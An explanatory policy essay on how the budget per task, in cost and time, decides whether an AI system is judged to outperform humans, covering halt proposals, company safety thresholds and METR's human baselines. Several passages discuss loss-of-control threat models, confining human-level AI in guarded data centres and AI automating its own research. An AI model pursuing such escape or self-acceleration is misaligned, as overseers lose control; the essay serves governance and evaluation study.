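# Cost and speed limits when testing whether AI beats humans across most domains

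## Why the budget decides whether a machine beats a person

A generality threshold is the point at which AI outperforms humans in most or all domains. A law, treaty or company policy can use it to trigger a rule such as a halt to training. To check whether an AI system has reached the threshold, testers give people and the system the same tasks and compare their scores. But the system's score can vary greatly with how much computation the testers pay for on each task, and the best-known definitions don't specify an amount.

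### Who wants such a line, and why

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a prohibition, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In its press release, the institute wrote "most cognitive tasks" instead. The definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines why countries might agree to a moratorium out of self-interest, covers "virtually all economically relevant domains". "Most" requires much less than "essentially all", and none of the three wordings mentions cost.

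The main reason for wanting a halt is loss of control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can currently edit an AI system to give it a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in unfamiliar situations. They would stop development before AI reaches human level across all domains and can automate AI research, because such systems might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years.

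Other people want a pause at roughly the human level. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The pause would come in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, describe such systems as like humans, but cheaper and faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the case for stopping there is that people could still confine AI of that level in guarded data centres, which would not work for superintelligence. Meanwhile, the confined systems could research how to make their successors safe.

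Critics mostly object that a halt is unworkable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions the lack of ways to verify compliance and quotes the warning that a country halting alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Whether or not they are right, anyone who adopts such a line will need a way to tell when a system has crossed it.

### The vocabulary of a test

An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training compute is the computation used to build the model before it is put to use. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it works on a task. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a running cost that recurs with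 every request.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes (often a short word or a piece of a longer one), and providers usually bill by the token. Using more tokens can improve a model's answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power to generate intermediate steps before its final answer, and reports particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A tester can also allow repeated attempts or run several copies at once, and none of these methods changes the model's weights.

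A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and multiple turns during a test. It can matter as much as the model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a model with modest abilities on its own can become a powerful agent inside a loop with tools and lasting memory. Cost per task is the total spent on a test, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks attempted.

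The machine is compared with a human baseline, which is the measured performance, time and cost of people on the same tasks. The choice of people matters because a system can outperform a typical adult but not a specialist on the same benchmark. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to the phrase "human-level AI" for this reason, since it leaves unclear which humans and which capabilities it refers to.

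Existing rules avoid this problem by counting training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari points out that neither attaches any obligation to inference. Proposed treaties mostly start from the same measure. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and described training compute as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve scrutiny. Many of the proposals then use test results to decide whether developers may continue.

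Training compute has the advantage that inspectors can count it, but it is becoming a worse proxy for capability because developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in the compute for the main stage of training. On that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10^27. The rule is approximate, and many techniques stop helping well before a factor of 10,000. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* summarizes the paper more cautiously, stating only that inference scaling "potentially" undermines rules based on training compute. Still, a regulator who wants to know whether AI outperforms people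 will at some point have to test it against them, and the result will depend directly on the budget per task.

### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a human expert scores 85% on a benchmark at a cost of $100 a task, while an AI system scores 60% at $5 a task, 80% at $100 and 92% at $5,000 (all figures are invented). Of these three budgets, the system outperforms the expert only at $5,000 a task.

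Whether a machine beats a person can depend on which of three budget rules the test uses. The equal-cost rule requires the machine to win at a cost per task no higher than the human's. The capped-budget rule allows any cost up to a stated sum per task, which can far exceed the human's cost. The no-limit rule counts a win achieved with any amount of inference compute.

| Rule | System may spend per task | System's score | Expert's score | Who is ahead |
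|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-cost | $100 | 80% | 85% | Expert |
| Capped-budget, with a $5,000 cap | Up to $5,000 | 92% | 85% | System |
| No-limit | Any amount | At least 92% | 85% | System |

With the same weights, the system loses under the first rule and wins under the second. If a win triggers a halt to training, the choice of rule alone determines whether the halt begins.

The size of the cap matters as much as whether there is one. The three measurements show only that the system passes 85% somewhere between $100 and $5,000. If its score rises by the same amount each time spending doubles, it would reach 85% at about $510 a task. A $400 cap and a $600 cap would then produce opposite verdicts, and a drafter who chose either because it was a round number would unknowingly decide the result.

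McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, that ten times the usual token budget added about 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a far larger increase added almost nothing on a set of medical ones. These uneven gains make it harder to judge whether AI wins in "most domains" than whether it wins on a single benchmark. Ord expects extra inference to help most where solutions can be checked objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming. A larger budget will therefore turn losses into wins in some domains but not others, and that alone may give AI a win in more than half of all the domains tested.

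The wording of a threshold sometimes suggests a budget rule. Plan A describes the AI at the stopping point as "cheaper" than people, so the invented system, which beats the expert only at several times the expert's price, would not qualify. The Future of Life Institute's press release defines superintelligence as AI "capable of" outperforming all humans. On a natural reading, a system that does so at $5,000 a task would qualify, regardless of the cost. Neither phrase was probably meant to set a budget rule, but a court or an inspectorate would have to infer one from the wording.

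This case is plausible enough that a drafter should address it in the main text. Ord asks whether the first AI systems to outdo people at some occupation will cost more or less to run than a worker costs to employ. Earlier trends pointed to much less. But he argues that each further tenfold increase in inference may raise the running cost by up to ten times, so there may be an initial period in which AI matches people but costs more than they do. During that period, the equal-cost rule and the no-limit rule would give different results.

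### Money and time are separate limits

A budget in dollars does not determine how much wall-clock time the machine is allowed, meaning the time from start to finish, however many people or machines work in parallel. Suppose the tokens in the example cost $10 per million, and one copy of the system produces 100 of them a second. Then $5,000 buys 500 million tokens, which a single copy needs about 58 days to produce. A hundred copies running in parallel produce them in about 14 hours for the same money. If the expert's $100 paid for an hour's work, both setups are slower than the expert.

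The two versions may also score differently, so the 92% in the example might fall if the budget is split. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the system works step by step in a lasting environment, such as a computer it is operating.

A time limit alone does not cap spending, because a tester with enough chips can run thousands of copies for the same hour. Evaluators have not settled on one kind of limit. McFadyen and colleagues found published tests that capped tokens, turns or wall-clock time, and had to convert all the limits to tokens to compare them. On one benchmark of software tasks, a 3.3-hour limit came to about 7.3 million tokens, but a faster model would have used more in the same time.

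Cost and speed also raise different concerns. Cost per task matters most for whether employers would replace people and how many copies anyone could afford to run. Speed matters more for how quickly AI could advance research, or act before anyone has time to respond. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Kokotajlo, in the interview with Rodriguez, speaks of AI researchers "thinking at 100x speed". But Ord adds that systems which reach human-level ability through heavy inference may be slower than people. A system that works at 100 times human speed and one that is slower than a person could earn the same score at the same cost per task, but few people would call them equally dangerous.

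### What a tester has to settle

Testers need to set the budget rule first, stating the amount of any spending cap and a separate time limit. They need to do this before the test, because a tester who already knows that the system wins at $5,000 and loses at $100 is also choosing the result when choosing the rule.

The comparison also depends on what each side's cost includes. The expert's $100 might cover only wages for time worked, or it might also cover recruitment, training and the hours of people who failed. The system's $5,000 may or may not include the cost of checking many candidate answers to find the good one. If the rule is to compare both sides at equal cost, these accounting choices alone can change the result.

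After that, the tester has to measure scores at enough budgets to see where the machine passes the human, which takes more than three, and report the harness along with the scores. The human also has to be tested at more than one budget. The hypothetical expert had $100 a task. With $5,000, the same expert could take a week or bring in colleagues, and might score above 92%. In that case, the machine wins under the cap only because the cap applies to one side.

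Last, the tester has to decide how long the result stays valid. If the price of inference falls by a factor of ten, a run that cost $5,000 costs $500, and a system that failed under a $1,000 cap can later pass unchanged. A better harness can also turn a fail into a pass. Any report that AI does not outperform humans in most domains should therefore include the test date, the prices used and the date of the next test.

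## Choosing the budget rule: equal cost, a fixed cap or no limit

Someone drafting a budget rule will probably start from published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and of related ideas such as superintelligence. A few limit the machine's cost. Most, including two that OpenAI has tied to promises to stop what it is doing, don't mention cost.

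### What published definitions require on cost

Surveys of AI researchers state the cost condition most plainly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This is slightly stricter than the equal-cost rule, since a machine that outperforms humans at the same cost does not qualify. AI could outperform humans at a higher cost years earlier, so the survey's forecasts are a poor guide to when it would meet a threshold with a high cost cap.

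AI companies also compare costs in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a level for models that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". This is close to the equal-cost rule. "All-inclusive" suggests that more than the bill for tokens counts, but the definition doesn't list which costs to include. It also gives no figure for "approximately", so testers could disagree about whether a system that costs twice as much as the team qualifies.

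Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could take over the work of its whole research staff "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". This wording took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It amounts to a capped-budget rule with the cap at five times the human cost. For the invented expert who scores 85% at $100 a task, the cap would be $500. If the invented system's score rises evenly with each doubling of spending, it reaches 84.9% at that price and falls just short of the expert, but it would pass if the cap were six times the human cost.

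Both companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up research without necessarily replacing the researchers, and these have no cost clause. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies when a model has helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Anthropic considers its threshold met if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the difference. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms combined, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

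OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no cost clause for automated research either. Its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement covers "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promises to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so this is a real example of a halt that begins when AI outperforms people. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model.

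A threshold based on effects doesn't need a cost clause. If AI costs too much to run widely, it can't double a company's rate of progress, so the company's budget acts as the cap. OpenAI's threshold of "a superhuman research-scientist agent" describes an ability instead, and OpenAI doesn't state how much the agent can cost to run and still qualify.

Anthropic has already used the condition without a cost limit. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not have to show that Claude, its model, could replace the research staff within the cost limit, a factor of 5. If a threshold can be met through either a condition with a cost limit or one without, the cost limit can't stop it from being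 met. Effects are also hard to judge. METR, an independent evaluator with access to non-public data, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Efficiency could refer to money, but it could also refer to computing resources or to the number of actions a system needs to learn a game, which ARC Prize treats as distinct. A system could need fewer actions than a person and still cost more, so a drafter who borrows the phrase has to specify a unit, such as dollars or actions.

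The other well-known definitions are silent on cost:

- OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, refers to AGI repeatedly without offering a new definition.
- Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI*, rank systems against skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least at their 50th percentile and an "Expert" system at least at their 90th.
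- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score speed as one of ten abilities, but not cost.
- The *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted earlier, compares AI with "all humans" but names no budget.

If a definition of AGI doesn't specify a budget, each side in a dispute can pick the one that suits it. OpenAI's Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and will start assisting it. Whether that promise applies could depend on the budget. If the rival's system outperforms people at most work but costs fifty times as much as they do, OpenAI could argue that such an expensive system doesn't "outperform" workers commercially. The rival could answer that "economically valuable" describes the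 work, not the price of the machine. Both readings are reasonable, and the Charter sets no cost limit that would settle the dispute.

The table applies each definition to a system that can beat experts across the required range of tasks, but only by spending $5,000 per task when the experts cost $100.

| Definition | Words about cost | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | "better and more cheaply" | No |
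| Google DeepMind, automation level | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | No |
| Anthropic, replacement of researchers | "within a factor of 5" | No, the cap is $500 |
| ARC Prize, AGI | "as efficiently as a human can" | No if efficiency means money, possibly if it means actions |
| Acceleration thresholds of Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | Only if the developer can afford enough of this work to speed up progress |
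| OpenAI, "superhuman research-scientist agent" | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Charter, *Levels of AGI*, *A Definition of AGI*, *Statement on Superintelligence* | None | Unclear, though a literal reader would probably accept it |

### Equal cost and the replacement of workers

The equal-cost rule is the natural test of whether machines are about to take people's jobs. Employers care what acceptable work costs, and a system that needs $5,000 to beat a $100 expert is no threat to the expert's job. According to Ord, once a human-level system costs much less than human labour, its owner could deploy it immediately at a large profit and use the money to rent chips for more copies, which would earn more profit. A system that costs more than the people it replaces can't fund more copies this way. The rule therefore suits laws on retraining, unemployment insurance or the taxation of automated work.

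But even for this purpose the rule can lag, because employers can split work between humans and machines. The invented system scores 60% at $5 a task. Suppose an employer gives it every task first and passes only its failures to the expert. The average cost falls from $100 to $45, which is $5 for the machine plus 40% of $100 for the expert. The combination also outscores the expert working alone if the expert solves more than 62.5% of the tasks the machine failed. The expert has then lost 60% of the work but is still ahead under the equal-cost rule.

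This arrangement depends on someone being able to spot the machine's failures cheaply. Where that is difficult, as in legal advice or medical diagnosis, the employer would have to pay an expert to check each answer and would lose much of the saving. Where work can be checked automatically, a drafter who wants the test to capture the replacement of workers should also measure how many tasks employers could hand to the machine.

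The rule has two other weaknesses. Wages differ between countries, so a system could meet the threshold where an expert earns $100 but not where an equally good expert earns $20. This is a problem for a treaty, which needs one verdict for all its members. Developers can also influence the machine's cost. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could raise its prices, or delay building a more efficient version of a model that already beats experts at high cost. Testers can reduce this problem by estimating the cost of the computation instead of using the list price, but they can't measure a version that hasn't been built.

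### A cap for harms that need only one success

For some harms, the usual price of the work hardly matters. An attacker who needs only one way into a power grid's control system can fail hundreds of times and still succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A system might succeed 1% of the time at $1,000 an attempt, while an expert succeeds half the time for the same money. Under the equal-cost rule, the expert wins easily. But an attacker who spends $100,000 on the system has a 63% chance of at least one success, and with $1 million the chance is above 99.9%. The chances would be lower in practice, because a model often repeats the same mistake, the attacker has to recognize a success, and failed attempts may alert the defender. Still, the equal-cost comparison would show almost none of this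 danger.

Somebody could spend 100,000 times the usual amount on inference for a few important tasks and get results typical of a more advanced model, if the extra inference still helps at that scale. Ord expects this to be among the first ways that heavy inference undermines rules based on training compute.

A drafter setting a cap has to decide whose spending it should represent. Company frameworks offer some precedents. OpenAI tests its models with the strongest settings and the best available harnesses to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from them. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a "well-resourced team", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with "millions of dollars available" and help from recent PhDs. Until 2024, Anthropic also had a fixed testing budget of 1% of compute. It now requires testers to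 match the effort it expects from adversaries. A fixed percentage is easier to audit, but it isn't tied to what an attacker can afford.

To turn a total budget into a cap per task, the drafter needs a rough estimate of how many tasks the harmful project involves. If the project has about 200 tasks, each similar in size to those in the benchmark, a programme with $5 million can spend $25,000 a task. A state with $5 billion for the same project can spend $25 million a task, a thousand times as much. A treaty that treats governments as possible culprits therefore needs a far higher cap than a law aimed at small groups.

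If a halt is meant to prevent loss of control, the developer is the spender to worry about most. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, and a leading developer already has the chips to try this. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. Using more inference per task reduces the number of copies proportionally. A developer that could run a million copies with the usual amount of inference could run 10,000 with 100 times as much, and only 100 with 10,000 times as much. Ten thousand AI researchers better than the human staff would transform a laboratory, but a hundred might not. The developer's total computing power therefore limits how high a cap is worth setting for automated research.

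Ord also argues that rules based on training compute single out dangerous models, whereas any threshold that includes inference depends on how people use a model, which is harder to regulate. Making the cap a test condition avoids most of this difficulty. The tester runs the model at up to $5,000 a task, and the verdict applies to the model even if most customers never spend more than $5 a task.

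False alarms are harder to avoid. A capped-budget rule could stop training because of a system too expensive for anyone to use widely, and everyone would lose the benefits of further progress in the meantime. A high cap makes this more likely, which is a good reason to base the cap on a particular spender and a particular harm.

A loss under the cap is also weaker evidence than a win. A win shows that the system can outperform people for that amount of money. After a loss, the same system might still win within the same cap if someone gave it a better harness. For this reason, OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

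### A costly win as an early warning

Falling prices are another reason not to rely only on an equal-cost rule. A win that costs $5,000 today will probably cost much less later, and developers can speed up that drop by using expensive runs to train a cheaper model.

Ord explains how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind started with a model that could judge a position without looking ahead. It had the model play 25,000 games against itself using a search that ran the model thousands of times to look ahead, which made the play stronger but slower. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search, so that its judgements without the search came closer to those made with it. Repeating the cycle improved the model further. Ord suggests that developers of language models could do something similar by generating many proofs and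 computer programs at high cost, keeping the good ones and training the next model on them.

The time between AI first beating humans at high cost and doing so cheaply could be valuable. If the first human-level systems cost more than human labour, Ord writes, researchers could study their safety and developers could demonstrate them to world leaders before the systems transform society. Politicians who doubt forecasts might take a working system more seriously.

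Nobody knows how much warning an expensive win would give, and a developer that trains on its own expensive runs could bring the cost down quickly. There is also no warning unless somebody pays for the expensive test. A tester who stops at $100 a task because the human costs $100 would miss an AI win that takes $5,000.

An early warning doesn't have to trigger the full halt. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones because a model could reach the main level before the next round of testing. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add thresholds below its existing ones for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. A drafter could similarly make a costly win trigger lighter duties, such as more frequent tests and stronger protection of the model's weights.

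### Why a rule with no limit is empty

Taken literally, the no-limit rule doesn't distinguish between AI systems, although it looks like the most cautious choice because it counts every success, however expensive. If a computer can check whether an answer is right, a program that tries every possible answer will eventually find the right one. Such a program needs no intelligence, and people could have written it in the 1950s.

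The search quickly becomes extremely long, because each extra bit (a 0 or a 1) in the answer doubles the number of possibilities. A 100-bit answer, about a dozen characters of stored text, has 2^100 possibilities, or about 10^30.

| Length of the answer | Possible answers | Longest search at a trillion tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | A billionth of a second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 second |
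| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |

Forty billion years is about three times the age of the universe. On average the program would find the answer in half that time, which is still longer than the universe has existed. But under a literal no-limit rule, the program counts as able to solve this task and every other task whose answers can be checked. The rule would therefore have required a halt before anyone had built a language model.

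Setting no limit also makes it impossible to show that a system is below the threshold. A system that loses at $1 million a task might win at $10 million. A plateau in its scores is some evidence that it wouldn't, but a new technique may make extra spending useful again. Ord notes that OpenAI ran its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model, and scores were still rising.

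Supporters of a no-limit rule would reply that they mean any amount somebody could really spend, which excludes blind guessing. That is sensible, but it is a capped budget with the figure left out. Once the drafter supplies a realistic figure, the cap rules out the 100-bit search. Even at a million billion guesses per dollar, the full search would cost more than a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's annual output.

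At the same price, however, a 64-bit search costs only about $18,000, which a state could easily afford. Many benchmarks have far shorter answers. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the tester counts a task as solved when any attempt is right, a program that guesses every number will get a perfect score in a thousand tries per task. A cap therefore needs a second safeguard, such as requiring one final answer per task, chosen without access to the answer key. Repeated tries are legitimate when the real task comes with its own checker, as in password cracking. The tester can then run a blind guesser on the same budget and drop any task it solves.

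### Whether the human should get the larger budget too

Giving the human the same $5,000 as the machine changes who the machine is competing against, even though equal budgets seem fair. The money pays for fifty attempts by experts, or for a team that divides up the work, checks its own results and calls in specialists.

A system that beats one expert at fifty times the cost may well lose to a team of three. If three experts are each right 85% of the time, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote, they are right 94% of the time, for $300. The invented system scores 92% at $5,000. Real experts tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so the gain from a team would be smaller, and in some work extra people add almost nothing.

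Some thresholds compare AI with groups. Google DeepMind's automation level refers to "any team of researchers" at Google, and Anthropic's threshold refers to its entire research staff. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is ambiguous, because "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The second reading is much more demanding, because a company of ten thousand people can design an aircraft engine and no single person can.

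The right human comparison depends on what the people concerned could do without the AI. If an employer has $100 for a task and that would hire one expert, the AI should be compared with one expert. For an attacker, it should be compared with whatever else the same money would buy. OpenAI takes this approach in one of its criteria for deciding which dangers to track, which requires that the harm be impossible with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If $5,000 would hire a team that does the job equally well, an AI that does it for $5,000 adds little danger.

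Often, though, the attacker can't hire the team at any price. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a model that replaces scarce experts, so that a project no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Most of them would refuse, and some would report the offer to the police. A test that gave the human side $5,000 worth of these specialists' time would compare the model with people the attacker could never recruit, and so understate the danger. The human side should receive the larger budget only if the spender could use the money to hire people.

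The choice is less clear for loss of control. The people who would have to contain a dangerous system work in organizations, which favors comparing it with a team. But a halt is meant to happen before AI can outdo organizations, and a comparison with single experts would trigger it earlier and leave some margin. That comparison would also produce more false alarms, and governments might refuse to sign a treaty that halts training over a system their own laboratories can still beat. On balance, the single expert looks like the better opponent for the trigger. A tester should still measure a team, because the gap between the AI and the team shows how much margin is left.

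### Which rule fits which purpose

Labour policy should use the equal-cost rule, with the human paid a normal wage. The same rule suits Plan A's pause, which is meant for AI that is cheaper than people. Policies against deliberate misuse need a fixed cap based on what the likely attacker can spend, and should compare the AI with the people that attacker could hire. Researchers can use a no-limit test to find where a system's scores level off, but the result shouldn't trigger any policy.

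Choosing a budget rule is harder for a generality threshold that halts training, because the threshold covers many domains and beating humans at high cost is more dangerous in some than in others. A system that writes better advertising copy than a professional at fifty times the cost is not a threat. An expensive system that beats human AI researchers is more worrying, because a developer can run the system on its own computing power, choose the few problems that matter most and use the answers to train a better model that costs less to run. Within the same threshold, a drafter could therefore apply the capped-budget rule to AI research and to fields where a single success can cause great harm, and the equal-cost rule to everything else.

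This takes only one round of testing, because a tester who measures scores all the way up to the cap also gets the score at the human's cost and can report both. The results would then include the domains where the AI wins only by spending more than the human. Those wins wouldn't count towards the halt, but regulators could use them to decide how soon to test again.

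## Counting what the human and the machine each cost

Under an equal-cost rule, the machine's budget equals the human's cost. If testers estimate that an expert costs $100 per task when the true figure is $200, the machine's budget is half what it should be. A capped-budget rule avoids this problem because the cap is a stated sum, but testers still have to decide which of the machine's expenses count towards it.

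### The human's rate, hours and preparation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task on its public set of 220 tasks. At each occupation's median US wage, this time cost $361 a task, or about $54 an hour. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, so hiring them would probably cost more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) assumed a rate of $143.61 an hour for METR's software tests, the average salary at one engineering grade at Google. At that rate, 404 minutes would cost $967. The gap is partly due to the different occupations and partly due to pricing a typical worker in the first case and a well-paid one in the second.

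A wage leaves out the benefits, payroll taxes and equipment that an employer also pays for. Token prices normally have to cover the provider's staff and buildings, so the comparable human cost is the total that an employer or client pays.

The number of hours is uncertain too. GDPval's experts reported their own times, which other professionals then checked. METR recorded people at work, but some of that time had little to do with the task. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

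The cost of human work can depend heavily on how well the person already knows the material. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both did it perfectly. At $100 an hour, the fix costs about $8 from the maintainer and $135 from the contractor. The maintainer is cheaper because METR has already paid for the time it took to learn the code. An employer deciding whether to replace the maintainer should therefore use the $8 figure, while a tester comparing a person and a model that are both new to the code should use $135.

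Testers also have to choose whose time to count. Suppose three experts solve a task in one, two and six hours. At $100 an hour, the fastest costs $100 and the average is $300. METR uses the geometric mean (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 6, or 2.3 hours), which gives $229. The geometric mean suits METR's statistical model, but the ordinary average is right for working out a bill, because multiplying it by the number of tasks gives the total paid. METR (2026) says in a note on the limits of its method that the ordinary average would raise its human times by about 25%. If the human side instead enters the best of three answers, testers have to charge for all nine hours, or $900.

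### Timing only the people who succeed

METR uses its human times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. For its main set of software tasks, METR had about 460 human attempts and used times only from the 286 that succeeded.

Timing only successful attempts can make people look much cheaper than they are. Suppose ten experts try a task at $100 an hour. Four solve it in two hours each, and six give up after four hours each. Timing only the successes gives a cost of $200 per solution. But the whole group worked 32 hours to produce four solutions, so each solution cost $800. Under the equal-cost rule, counting the failures would make the machine's budget four times as large.

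Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts because measuring how people's success rises with time would have required far more attempts, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. They acknowledge that leaving failures out makes tasks look shorter and so understates what models can do. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. METR's later note mentions survival analysis as a partial remedy. It treats a failed four-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than four hours.

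Leaving out failures also hides how often people fail. Everyone in the timed group succeeded, so a model with an 80% success rate seems to be competing with people who never fail. When Kwa and colleagues measured people the same way they measured models, the human time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid participants for up to eight hours a task. The researchers think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low.

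A blog post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that even imperfect human success rates are a better standard than a fixed 50%. But the result depends heavily on how hard the people tried. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that if well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would match them only up to tasks of about 36 minutes. Statistics can't correct for low effort, so testers have to pay people enough to keep trying.

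### The dispute over METR's human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the times METR recorded for humans are too long. METR paid contractors $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. Witkin argues that everyone else earned more by working slowly. METR found most of the contractors through its employees' professional networks, and they had little of the background that someone doing the same work in a job would have. Witkin also estimates that METR had only about three successful attempts per task.

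Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite incentive in their own payment scheme, which encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Both effects could occur at once. Slow work would lengthen the successful attempts, and early exits would remove difficult cases from the average.

METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared. In a January 2026 note answering criticisms in general, METR accepts that top engineers would be faster and that different timing conventions could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's current description of its method, also says that its times "likely overestimate how long a human expert takes". METR's main defence in the note is that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so errors in the human times hardly change the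 estimated rate of AI improvement. Witkin rejects this because specialists might save most of their time on the longest tasks, which would make progress look slower.

Even if the defence is correct, it doesn't help much with a threshold. If every human time were five times too long, the growth rate would stay the same, but an equal-cost rule would give the machine five times too much money. Witkin's strongest evidence for an error of that size is the gap between contractors and maintainers, which comes from just four comparisons on code where background knowledge was unusually valuable. METR designed its main tasks to need little background. The gap is a good reason to time specialists on some of those tasks, but not to divide all the human times by five.

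### The machine's bill

The simplest estimate of the machine's cost is the provider's list price multiplied by the tokens used, but discounts can make the actual cost much lower. An agent working in many steps often resends the whole record of its work at each step, and providers commonly charge less for text they have recently processed, known as cached tokens. If an agent takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to the record each time, it sends about 10.1 million tokens in total, of which 9.9 million are repeats. At $3 per million tokens, the input costs $30.30, or $3.57 if repeats are charged at a tenth of the normal price. Providers may also offer discounts for jobs that can wait, but a test with a tight time limit can't use them.

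The list price may be well above or below what the provider spends to run the model. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens but spends $3 to generate them, a customer can get 500 million tokens for $5,000, while the provider can generate about 1.7 billion for the same amount. A test meant to represent an outside attacker should therefore use prices open to any customer, and a test of automated AI research should use the developer's own cost. Outsiders can estimate that cost from chip time. Kwa and colleagues report that the models in their study used roughly 50,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, including preliminary experiments. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $100,000.

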